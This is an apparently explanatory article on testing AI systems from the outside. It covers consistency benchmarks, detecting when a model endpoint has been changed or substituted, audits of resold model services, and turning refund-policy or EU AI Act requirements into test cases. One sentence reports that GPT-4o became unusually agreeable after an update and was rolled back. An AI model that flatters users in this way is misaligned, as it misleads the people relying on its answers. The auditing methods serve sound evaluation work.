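# Testing the Behaviour of AI Models Without Reference to Their Architecture: Consistency Benchmarks and Normalised Metrics

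## What it means to test behaviour without knowing the architecture

In behavioural testing, a tester sends inputs to an AI model, records its outputs or actions, and compares them with a stated requirement. The practice comes from software engineering, where black-box testers base their test cases on a specification of what a program should do, without reading its code. Similarly, a tester can assess an AI model without examining its internals, including its architecture, the plan by which a neural network turns one text into another. An architecture-agnostic test has inputs, a scoring rule and a pass mark that make no reference to that plan, so a tester can apply it to two quite different models and compare the results.

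Suppose a shop uses a language model to decide refund requests. Its policy allows refunds of up to $100 within 30 days of delivery, once the customer has proved their identity. Someone who knows nothing about the model can still check its decisions. It should approve an $80 request from a verified customer on day 12 and reject the same request on day 45. It should give ten copies of a request the same decision, and treat a curt customer no worse than a polite one. Each of these is a behavioural property, a statement about outputs or actions that can be checked from outside.

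A tester who doesn't know an agent's architecture can also check whether it completed its task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches such a test for a support agent handling refunds. The agent must verify the customer's identity, keep the refund at or below $100 and send a confirmation, and the test then checks the records for a processed refund and a resolved ticket. Checking the records matters because a booking agent can tell a customer "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. The tester learns much less from outside checks about why an agent acted as it did.

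### Why auditors want such tests

Companies rarely let outsiders look inside their models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) attributes this to trade secrets, privacy and security, and notes that California's consumer privacy law expressly exempts businesses from disclosing trade secrets in their risk assessments. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators of the most advanced models often work only with inputs and outputs, and those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had at most a week.

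Even a full description of the architecture would not be enough to predict how the refund model behaves, because the same architecture, trained on other data or from other starting values, can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor needs access to the trained model itself, and they compare black-box access to crash-testing a car without inspecting its components.

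Suppliers also replace their models often. A test that depends on a model's inner workings has to be rewritten each time, but Cen and Alur argue that a black-box test can be reused as long as the types of input and output stay the same. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from that condition, which is easy to overlook.

Some rules also apply to every supplier alike. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. It covers any "computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that substantially assists a hiring decision. The same audit procedure therefore has to work for both a simple scoring formula and a chatbot. The city asks for figures such as selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, which an auditor can calculate from the decisions alone. Buyers have a similar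 need. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists procurement among the decisions that good evaluation practice should inform.

Cen and Alur observe that the New York rules leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

### The system under test

The refund model raises the same question, since the customer never deals with a bare model. Several layers produce the decision:

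- The weights are the numbers that training sets inside the network.
- The tokeniser cuts text into tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes. Tokenisers differ, so "$100.00" may be two tokens for one model and five for another.
- The decoding settings control how software picks each token from the probabilities the model computes.
- The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, in this case the refund policy.
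- Filters screen messages on the way in and out, and may block or replace them.
- Tools let the model act, for instance by looking up an order or issuing a payment.
- The scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop of steps.
- The serving software runs all this on a provider's machines, sometimes with the weights rounded to save memory.

Together these make up the system under test. Similarly, in its ARIA evaluations, NIST (2025) tests an "application" that it accesses through a programming interface.

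The harness is the tester's own software, outside the system being tested, which poses the tasks, sets the limits and scores the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the word to the scripts and stand-in components that programmers use to run code under controlled conditions, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that the current literature uses "harness", "scaffold" and even "agent" as synonyms. Anthropic separates an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness". The terms "harness" and "scaffold" are worth keeping strictly distinct, because the harness belongs to the tester and the scaffold belongs to the system being tested.

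If a tester confuses the model with its scaffold, the scaffold's effect can outweigh the difference being measured. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), whose "harness" is mostly the scaffold, reports that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 45.9% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Pro under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code. The gap of 9.5 points is well above the 2 to 4 points that papers commonly present as a meaningful advance. A scaffold has fewer chances to affect a refund agent that makes three tool calls than an agent working on these long programming tasks, but it would be unwise to assume that it has no effect.

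The auditor therefore has to choose what to measure. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* describes the choice as between evaluating the complete system as deployed and isolating the model's contribution to its performance. A consumer regulator wants to evaluate the complete system, since that is what refuses people their money. A shop that already owns a scaffold and is choosing a model to put in it wants to isolate the model's contribution.

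Decoding settings show how much a seemingly minor layer can do. For each possible next token *i* the model computes a raw score *z*ᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose that at the decisive point "approve" scores 2, "deny" scores 1, and no other token has a realistic chance. At *T* = 1 the probability of approval is 0.73. It rises to 0.88 at *T* = 0.5, falls to 0.62 at *T* = 2, and approaches 1 as *T* approaches zero. Two related settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With top-p at 0.7 and *T* = 1, only "approve" is kept, so every customer gets a refund, although the weights are the same as in the other cases.

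### Four ways to build a language model

A transformer, the most common design, generates text one token at a time from left to right, and each new token can depend directly on all the earlier ones. A "dense" transformer uses all its weights to process every token.

A mixture-of-experts model is usually a transformer in which some layers consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

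A state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of every earlier token. A test with long inputs, such as a very long complaint with an order number at the top, may therefore reveal a weakness that a test with short inputs would not.

A diffusion language model begins with masked or scrambled text and restores it over several passes, often filling in many positions at once.

The refund letter looks much the same whichever of these wrote it, but the differences can affect test results. Even at temperature zero, a system may answer the same message differently on different occasions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the EU, lists batching by the provider as one cause. Servers process many customers' requests together, and according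 to *RaMP* (2026), the batch changes on every pass through the network and each mixture-of-experts layer then routes it differently. A tiny numerical shift near a routing boundary could, in principle, send a token to another expert.

It is uncertain whether this makes mixture-of-experts models less repeatable in practice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) varied the batch context in five repeated sweeps and counted distinct completions. Among the dense models, Qwen3-8B gave one and Qwen3-14B gave two. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two and gpt-oss-20b gave three or four. But the prompts, model sizes and serving software also differed, and nobody recorded which experts the routers selected. Since Qwen3-14B gave two completions, a dense model cannot be assumed to repeat itself.

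### Degrees of access

How much a tester can examine depends on what the supplier or operator reveals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives the usual terms for the types of access. Black-box access lets the tester choose inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access gives a full view, including the weights. "Outside-the-box" access means access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

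The grey band causes trouble. Charnock and colleagues place log-probabilities there, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text, along with control over sampling. For *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means server logs, the prompts in force and records of an agent's tool calls, without the weights. It is clearer to state what the tester actually gets:

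| Access | What it adds in the refund case | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The reply, approving or denying | Black-box |
| Text with log-probabilities | How strongly the model favoured "approve" over "deny" | Grey-box |
| Action logs | The lookups and payments, in order | Grey-box in *AI Forensics* |
| Internal activity | The network's activations while it processes the request | Grey-box if partial, white-box if full |

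Anyone who holds the weights can compute log-probabilities, and anyone with log-probabilities normally has the text as well, but action logs come from a separate source, so the rows can't be ranked from least to most access. The shop has its own agent's logs even if the model's supplier reveals only text, while a regulator who arrives after a complaint may have neither.

Log-probabilities reduce the need for repeated sampling. If a model has a 73% chance of giving approval, an estimate based on 100 sampled replies has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. When the decision depends on a single token, that token's log-probability gives the figure without sampling. Suppliers have a reason to withhold log-probabilities, since, as Charnock and colleagues note, an analyst can use them to work out details of the architecture.

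### What a test takes for granted

Log-probabilities also tie the test to a way of producing text. Many multiple-choice benchmarks never ask the model to write an answer. The harness computes the probability of each candidate answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. For an answer *x* of *L* tokens, it multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it:

*p*(*x*) = ∏ᵢ₌₁ᴸ *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

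That product suits a model that generates text from left to right. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that diffusion models generally do not use it, and many of them yield only a lower bound on the log-probability. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) adds that the gap between this bound and the true value varies with a model's internal structure and is generally intractable to compute, so comparing bounds is a poor way to choose between models with different structures.

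Researchers can work around this by replacing the exact calculation with an estimate. *The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II* (2026) did so to run multiple-choice tests on diffusion models, using 1,024 random samples. However, the choice of estimate affects the score. When *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) scored the same diffusion models under two rules, the change of rule alone made a small difference to average accuracy over eight benchmarks, between 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points depending on the variant.

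A fixed tool format involves a different kind of assumption. Suppose the harness accepts a refund only as a number in a field called "amount", and the agent sends "$80" with the dollar sign. The call fails even though the agent made the right decision. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran 14 models through one scaffold without adjusting it for any of them, and its tool format rejected 3.3% of all calls, at rates that differed between models. *Claw-Eval* cites those rates to show that the format does not favour Claude models, which seems fair, since four other models had fewer rejections than Claude Opus 4.6. The rates also show that a single format affects some models more than others. An agent may still complete the task by retrying a rejected call, but the retry uses up steps.

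The harness in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) requires less. It accepts any agent with a minimal Python interface and leaves the scaffold to whoever submits the agent. A test still needs some interface, so it can be agnostic only about what lies behind that interface.

### Three conditions for a fair comparison

Two suppliers might each offer the shop a refund system. One reports that its system followed the policy in 92% of decisions, and the other reports 88%. The four-point difference is meaningful only if both systems faced the same tasks under comparable conditions and the scores mean the same thing for each.

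The same tasks means the same requests with the same order records behind them, even if one system takes a web form and the other an email. If one supplier's requests were all clear-cut and the other's clustered around day 30, the percentages describe the requests as much as the systems. (Writing requests that differ in form and still call for the same decision is a craft of its own.)

Test conditions can be comparable without being identical. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to always keep scoring the same, but to choose how far to standardise prompts and settings according to the purpose of the test. A shop that plans to keep its current system prompt should test both models with it. If the shop wants to know what each model can do at its best, it should tune the prompt for each one, using requests that are not part of the final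 test. Either way, the tester should record the provider, the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning allowed and whether safeguards were on, because each can change the result.

The same system can get different scores depending on how success is defined. If an agent handles a certain request correctly 75% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts but a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic uses the second case to show how demanding reliability is. A supplier could print either number as the "success rate", though for refunds the lower one is closer to what customers will notice. Smaller conventions also affect scores. Two systems that behave identically will get different scores if one harness counts a handover to a human as a denial and another leaves it out of the total.

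## Establishing which system is being tested

A supplier reports a score of 92% for its refund system under a model name, such as "gpt-4o". The score applies to the system that answered the requests on the day of the test. If someone later changes the weights, the system prompt, a filter or the serving software, a shop using the refund system may get a different system under the same name.

In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable in ChatGPT after a training update, and the company rolled the update back within four days. The label stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where an auditor can cite a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from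 a file's contents that changes if the file does.

### What a model name refers to

The property that the hash has and the model name lacks is what Ristea and Mavroudis call referential stability. Let *i* be an identifier, such as a model name, and let *C* be a context, such as a period of time, a country or a group of users. On each occasion *c* within that context, the identifier leads to some configuration *r*(*i*; *c*) of the system under test, including the hardware it runs on. The identifier is stable over *C* if there is a single configuration *s* such that

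*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*

A name can be stable in a narrow context and unstable in a wider one. It might refer to one configuration all day in France and to another in the United States, where the provider is trying out a new filter. Later customers can therefore learn something from an audit of the refund system only if the name is stable across the times and places in which they use it. Otherwise the audit's claim is "unbound", meaning that it may be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can tell from the name which system that was.

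Providers offer models under dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as fixed versions. To check how fixed they are, Ristea and Mavroudis recorded system_fingerprint, a field in OpenAI's replies that OpenAI says identifies the configuration behind them. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 values, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 from a single US account, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draw), so that any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

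| Model family | Date in the name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 7.2% | 223 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |

In both families, each dated name had fewer fingerprints than the undated name, but still far more than one. Even for the steadiest, the May 2024 snapshot, the most common fingerprint appeared on fewer than one in five replies.

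The field is therefore not a stable reference. The May 2024 snapshot didn't necessarily behave in 37 different ways, though. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field covers, and a new value might reflect a move to another group of servers that leaves the replies almost unchanged. The definition concerns "materially different" configurations, and an auditor can't tell from fingerprints alone which changes were material. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface. An auditor who wants to know whether a system has changed therefore has to compare its replies.

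### Comparing two samples of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. The auditor collects one sample of completions from the endpoint (the internet address through which customers reach the model) and another from a reference, using the same prompts and settings for both. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

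The test needs a measure of similarity between two completions, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a kernel based on the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. For completions *y* and *y*′ to the same prompt, the kernel counts the positions at which they have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *y*′) = Σᵢ 1{*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ}

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares similarity within the samples with similarity between them:

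MMD = (average *k* within the reference sample) + (average *k* within the endpoint sample) − 2 × (average *k* between the samples)

Suppose the reference replies to a refund request with "Refund approved today" and "Refund approved now", while the endpoint replies "Refund denied today" and "Refund denied now". Counting each word as a token, the two reference replies match in two positions, and so do the two endpoint replies. The four pairs of one reference reply and one endpoint reply match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The discrepancy is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If the two systems were the same, the discrepancy would average zero over many samples.

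Two sets of completions from the same system will also differ somewhat by chance, so the auditor needs to know how much discrepancy is normal. The auditor can estimate this by pooling the completions, shuffling them into two new groups many times, and recalculating the discrepancy each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original discrepancy, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the systems are the same.

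In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia as prompts and drew 10 completions of up to 50 tokens for each. They looked for models with rounded weights or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the full-precision originals.

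The test uses only text, but it depends on the tokeniser. Two models that split text differently have no common token positions, so Gao and colleagues had to compare them character by character, which made the test worse at detecting rounding and watermarks. It still detected every swap between models of different families, and about three in four swaps between some members of the Llama family, Meta's series of open models.

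### Ranking one reply among many

Asking for ten replies to the same prompt costs money, and a dishonest provider may notice the pattern and send those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one reply per prompt and works with ordinary user requests. It proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor sends a prompt to the endpoint and keeps the reply.
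2. A trusted copy of the model generates *m* replies to the same prompt.
3. The auditor uses the trusted copy to score every reply. Each token has a place in the model's list of likely next tokens, with 1 for the most likely. The score is the average logarithm of these places, so a high score means unexpected wording.
4. The auditor calculates where the endpoint's reply falls among the others:

*r* = (number of reference replies with lower scores + *U* × number of ties) / *m*

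Here *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 70 of 100 reference replies score lower, 4 tie, and *U* is 0.25, then *r* = 0.71.

When the endpoint runs the same model as the trusted copy, its reply is just one more draw from the same source, so *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose one endpoint gets ranks of 0.12, 0.31, 0.48, 0.74 and 0.90 on five prompts, and another gets 0.71, 0.78, 0.86, 0.93 and 0.97. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far *n* ranks, sorted from lowest to highest, are from being evenly spread:

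ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

For five prompts, the evenly spread values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The endpoint with well-spread ranks gets ω² = 0.02, and the endpoint whose ranks bunch near the top gets 0.81. The cut-off for a 5% test is about 0.46, so the auditor rejects the second endpoint. A rank near the top means that the reply consists of words to which the trusted copy assigns low probability. A real audit would use far more than five prompts.

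Zhu and colleagues report that the rank test had more power than model equality testing in all their settings, given the same number of paid requests. But the auditor must have the model's weights, so the test works only on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and not on GPT or Claude. The score also relies on a ranking of next tokens, which a diffusion model does not naturally produce.

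### Setting a tolerance

A regulator who certified the refund system may not care if it starts writing "Hello" instead of "Hi". With enough data, a sensitive test will still flag the change. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures only the behaviour that matters to the auditor, and lets the auditor decide how large a change must be before the test flags it.

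A scoring function gives each reply a number between 0 and 1, for instance for how toxic it is. Let *P* be the distribution of scores from the certified version and *P*′ the distribution from the current one. The test looks for evidence against the hypothesis

*D*(*P*, *P*′) ≤ ε

where *D* is a distance between distributions and ε is the tolerance. Setting ε to zero makes any change in the scores count.

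Richter and colleagues build up the evidence as if the auditor were betting against this hypothesis, starting with a stake of 1. For each new prompt, the auditor obtains a score *b* from the certified version and *b*′ from the current one, and multiplies the stake by

*S* = (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / exp(ε)

The function φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts to tell the two sets of scores apart. If the true change is within the tolerance, the stake does not grow on average. When the stake reaches 20, the auditor can report a change with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

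Suppose, for simplicity, that φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′) is 0.1 on every prompt. With no tolerance, the stake passes 20 after 32 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.05, it takes 67 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.1, the stake slowly shrinks and the auditor never reports a change. Since the tolerance ε is a distance between outputs of φ, not a percentage of refund decisions, the auditor has to calibrate it, perhaps by measuring the distance an acceptable update produces.

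This method also lets the auditor check the result after every prompt and stop at any time. Ordinary tests don't allow this because repeating them makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who ran a separate test at the 5% significance level each day on an unchanged system would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days.

Richter and colleagues evaluated the method by removing the safety training from three open models in stages, making ten altered versions of each, and testing for changes in toxicity with ε set to zero. For Llama 3 8B, they detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. False alarms stayed below 5% for all three models.

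### What audits of real endpoints found

Gao and colleagues applied model equality testing to nine commercial providers of four Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints and cost less than $1 per endpoint. If the audit had the same 5% false-alarm rate as the simulations, chance would account for only one or two of these flags. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been.

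Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers, and audited 24 endpoints at three of them. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and matches the replies to the closest model in a library. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one only loosely.

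LLMmap matched "GPT-5" at two of the services to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But both endpoints scored within 8 percentage points of the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, much closer than a model of that size should come. LLMmap can only choose from its library, so the real model may have been a stronger one that the library lacked. The mismatch is good evidence that the endpoints differed from the official one, but weaker evidence of which model they served.

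All three services passed the identity check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% at the official endpoint to about 37% at the services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut the model's reasoning budget to save money, which would mean that customers got the right weights but a different system from the official one.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) compares endpoints by their answers to questions about obscure numerical facts. Near the limit of a model's knowledge, it often repeats the same answer, right or wrong, while other models give different ones. The auditor collects questions that the official endpoint answers consistently, then puts them to the reseller. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed from its earlier ones on 1.3% of 224 questions. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%,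 so the auditor flags a reseller only if its disagreement rate is significantly above that. One reseller with a rate of 5.4% passed, while others with 13.4% and 43.8% were flagged.

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints across six platforms and flagged seven, marking two of these as close to the threshold. Six of the seven were for Claude models and none were for GPT-5.4. Fang and colleagues caution that finding the cause of a mismatch would take more evidence.

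These three figures can't be averaged into a market-wide rate because each team chose its endpoints differently, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked at services whose supply routes were undocumented.

### Honest providers that fail

An endpoint can fail one of these tests even if it runs the advertised weights. Providers choose their own default temperature, penalise repeated words, or add a system prompt, and each of these changes the output. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to five models they ran themselves. Model equality testing wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases, and the rank test did so in 53%. When Fang and colleagues varied role prompts, temperatures and supporting documents, model equality testing gave false positives in 29 of 30 comparisons of a model with itself, while their own test gave none.

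Wang and colleagues avoid much of the problem by looking at a model's actions. They record which tool it picks when several do the same job, such as three ways of creating a calendar entry. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and a new system prompt rarely changes them. This method cut false alarms to 7% and still told apart all 630 pairs of different models, but it works only on systems that can call tools.

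Testers can also make the older tests more tolerant, but this reduces their power to detect substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated model equality testing and the rank test to accept between 16 and 19 ordinary configurations of each model. In the main comparisons, which used 200 short replies, neither recalibrated test ever caught a provider that answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model. The company's own test caught such a provider in 33% of simulated audits for one model and 89% for the other. TokenRhythm adapted the rival tests itself, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison.

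When a test flags an added system prompt, whether that is a false alarm depends on whether the audit concerns the model or the complete system. A shop checking that it gets the model it paid for needs a test that ignores the prompt, but a regulator who certified a complete refund system needs one that would detect a rewritten refund policy.

### What the tests need, and what a pass means

The tests differ in what the auditor must already have:

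| Test | What the auditor compares with | Log-probabilities | Queries in the published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Replies from the weights, or earlier replies from the endpoint | Not needed | 250 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the weights | From the local copy | One per prompt |
| Behavioural-shift test | Scored replies from the earlier version | Not needed | Hundreds |
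| Knowledge-boundary questions | The official endpoint | Not needed | 105 to 681 questions |
| Tool choices | The weights or the official endpoint | Not needed | 1,000 tool calls |

These methods can test an endpoint that returns only text or tool calls, without log-probabilities, but they also need a trustworthy reference, which is often harder to get. If a developer changes its own official endpoint, the only reference may be replies that somebody saved before the change.

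An endpoint that passes may still differ from the reference. When Zhang and colleagues set up endpoints with known models, model equality testing missed 18.67% of the substitutions and LLMmap missed 5%. A provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, a version of their test with two rounds of questions became 95% reliable only when a much cheaper model answered at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. A pass covers only the prompts and days that the auditor tried. Showing that two systems are close enough to count as equivalent requires a different kind of test.

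Providers could offer stronger evidence through cryptographic attestation, in which the model runs inside protected hardware that signs each reply with a code tied to the exact weights and settings. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this the best option for regulators because it would reveal even a change that the provider had tuned to escape detection. But it requires the provider's cooperation and equipment that AI companies have not yet installed on a commercial scale.

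### The record an auditor should keep

Without attestation, the auditor has to save enough to recognise the system later. For the refund system, the record should include:

- the date and time of each request, and the region and account it came from;
- the endpoint's address, the provider, the full model name with its date, any fingerprint and the price tier;
- the settings, including temperature, top-p, maximum length, seed and the amount of reasoning allowed;
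- every prompt in full, with the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools;
- a sample of raw replies and tool calls, with response times and token counts.

The price tier may affect which system is being tested. Fang and colleagues found seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. Their test flagged the cheaper version on five of those platforms and the more expensive version on only one.

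Nobody can recreate the raw replies afterwards, so an auditor who plans to use model equality testing could choose 25 refund requests and collect ten replies to each on the day of the audit, then ten more the same day to see how much the system varies when nothing has changed. Some of the requests should stay private. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing one set of test prompts so that others can repeat the check, and keeping another secret in case the provider has adapted to the public ones.

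After the audit, the auditor sends the same requests again. Zhang and colleagues recommend short checks every day or every few thousand requests for resold endpoints, because the reseller can switch models at any time. A shop that deals directly with the developer could reasonably check less often, with an extra check whenever the developer announces an update. If a check finds a change, the 92% applies only to the system as it was on the recorded date, and the auditor has to rerun the refund tests before applying the figure to the current system.

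## Turning a behavioural requirement into test cases

After identifying the refund system, an auditor decides which requests to send it and which responses to accept. Both decisions should follow from a written requirement. If the auditor instead collects requests that one supplier's system gets wrong, the test will be harder for that system than for other suppliers' systems.

### Where requirements come from

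The requirement may come from a contract, a developer's published specification or a law. The shop's contract with its supplier might include the refund policy, which is already close to a test because it sets limits in dollars and days. Developers' specifications tend to be vaguer. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, states that refusals should never be "preachy", so the tester has to decide what that means.

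Laws can be even vaguer. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A refund system would probably fall outside this category, but the article shows how much a legal requirement can leave for the tester to work out. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The article sets no figure for "appropriate". Read literally, "consistently" requires only that accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity hold steady over time. A system that made the right decision 92% of the time at launch and 92% a year later could meet that condition even if it sometimes gave identical requests different decisions.

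Another paragraph of the article comes closer to a test by requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. An auditor could check this resilience by adding typing errors to a set of requests and counting how many decisions change.

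Article 15 leaves the choice of measurements to others. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and providers to state their systems' accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including accuracy and robustness. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, can be presumed to comply with the law.

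To speed up work on standards for the EU AI Act, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if its public enquiry went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). By July 2026 they had published EN 18286, but it covers quality management, and most of the other standards for the Act were still drafts, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Sources disagree about whether EN 18286 is harmonised. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) marks it "Not Harmonized", while Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* calls it a harmonised standard that takes effect on 14 October 2026.

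The progress of the standard on accuracy and robustness is also unclear. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists it as draft prEN 18229-2, but in the Luxembourg sheet that number belongs to a draft on transparency, and there is no separate draft on accuracy and robustness. For now, an auditor can't take a pass mark for Article 15 from a standard. Companies have more time to prepare, though, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

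### Making the rule precise

Even the refund policy needs clarifying before it can be turned into test cases. "Within 30 days of delivery" does not specify whether the day of delivery is day 0 or day 1, and "up to $100" does not specify whether the limit includes postage. An auditor who guesses may fail a system only because it applied a different interpretation, so it is better to ask the shop and write the answers into the requirement.

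Suppose the shop replies that delivery day is day 0, that customers can still claim on day 30, and that the limit includes postage. The most informative cases lie right at the limits:

| Amount | Day | Identity | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 30 | Verified | Approve |
| $100.01 | 30 | Verified | Deny |
| $100.00 | 31 | Verified | Deny |
| $100.00 | 30 | Not verified | Deny |

Each of the three requests the system should deny breaks only one condition, so a wrong approval shows which condition the system failed to apply.

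### Testing without a known right answer

The decision in each of these cases is easy to mark because the policy fixes the right answer. The accompanying letter is harder to mark because many letters would be acceptable. In software testing, an oracle is a way to tell whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem is the lack of a reliable or affordable one. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that language models make this problem worse. Their outputs are open-ended, several answers may be valid, and both context and chance affect what a model writes, so even human labellers may disagree about what is correct.

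Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, gets around the problem by checking how two or more outputs relate to each other. Suppose a program calculates sines to 100 digits, and nobody has a more accurate program to check it against. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but does know that

sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*

The tester can therefore run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compare the results. If they differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong. If they match, both may still be wrong, since a program that always returned zero would pass.

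Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication. If the inputs to a program *f* satisfy one relation, *R*ᵢ, its outputs should satisfy another, *R*ₒ:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

In the sine example, *R*ᵢ is *x*₂ = π − *x*₁ and *R*ₒ is *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂). The original input, *x*₁, is the source, and the altered input, *x*₂, is the follow-up. Such a relation does not depend on the model's architecture, and it works with any number of source inputs, which reduces the work of testing.

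Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers. In most, the output should stay the same after a change to the input, such as different capitalisation. In others, the output should change in a particular way. For example, if a model states how two people in a text are related, swapping the parent and the child should reverse its answer.

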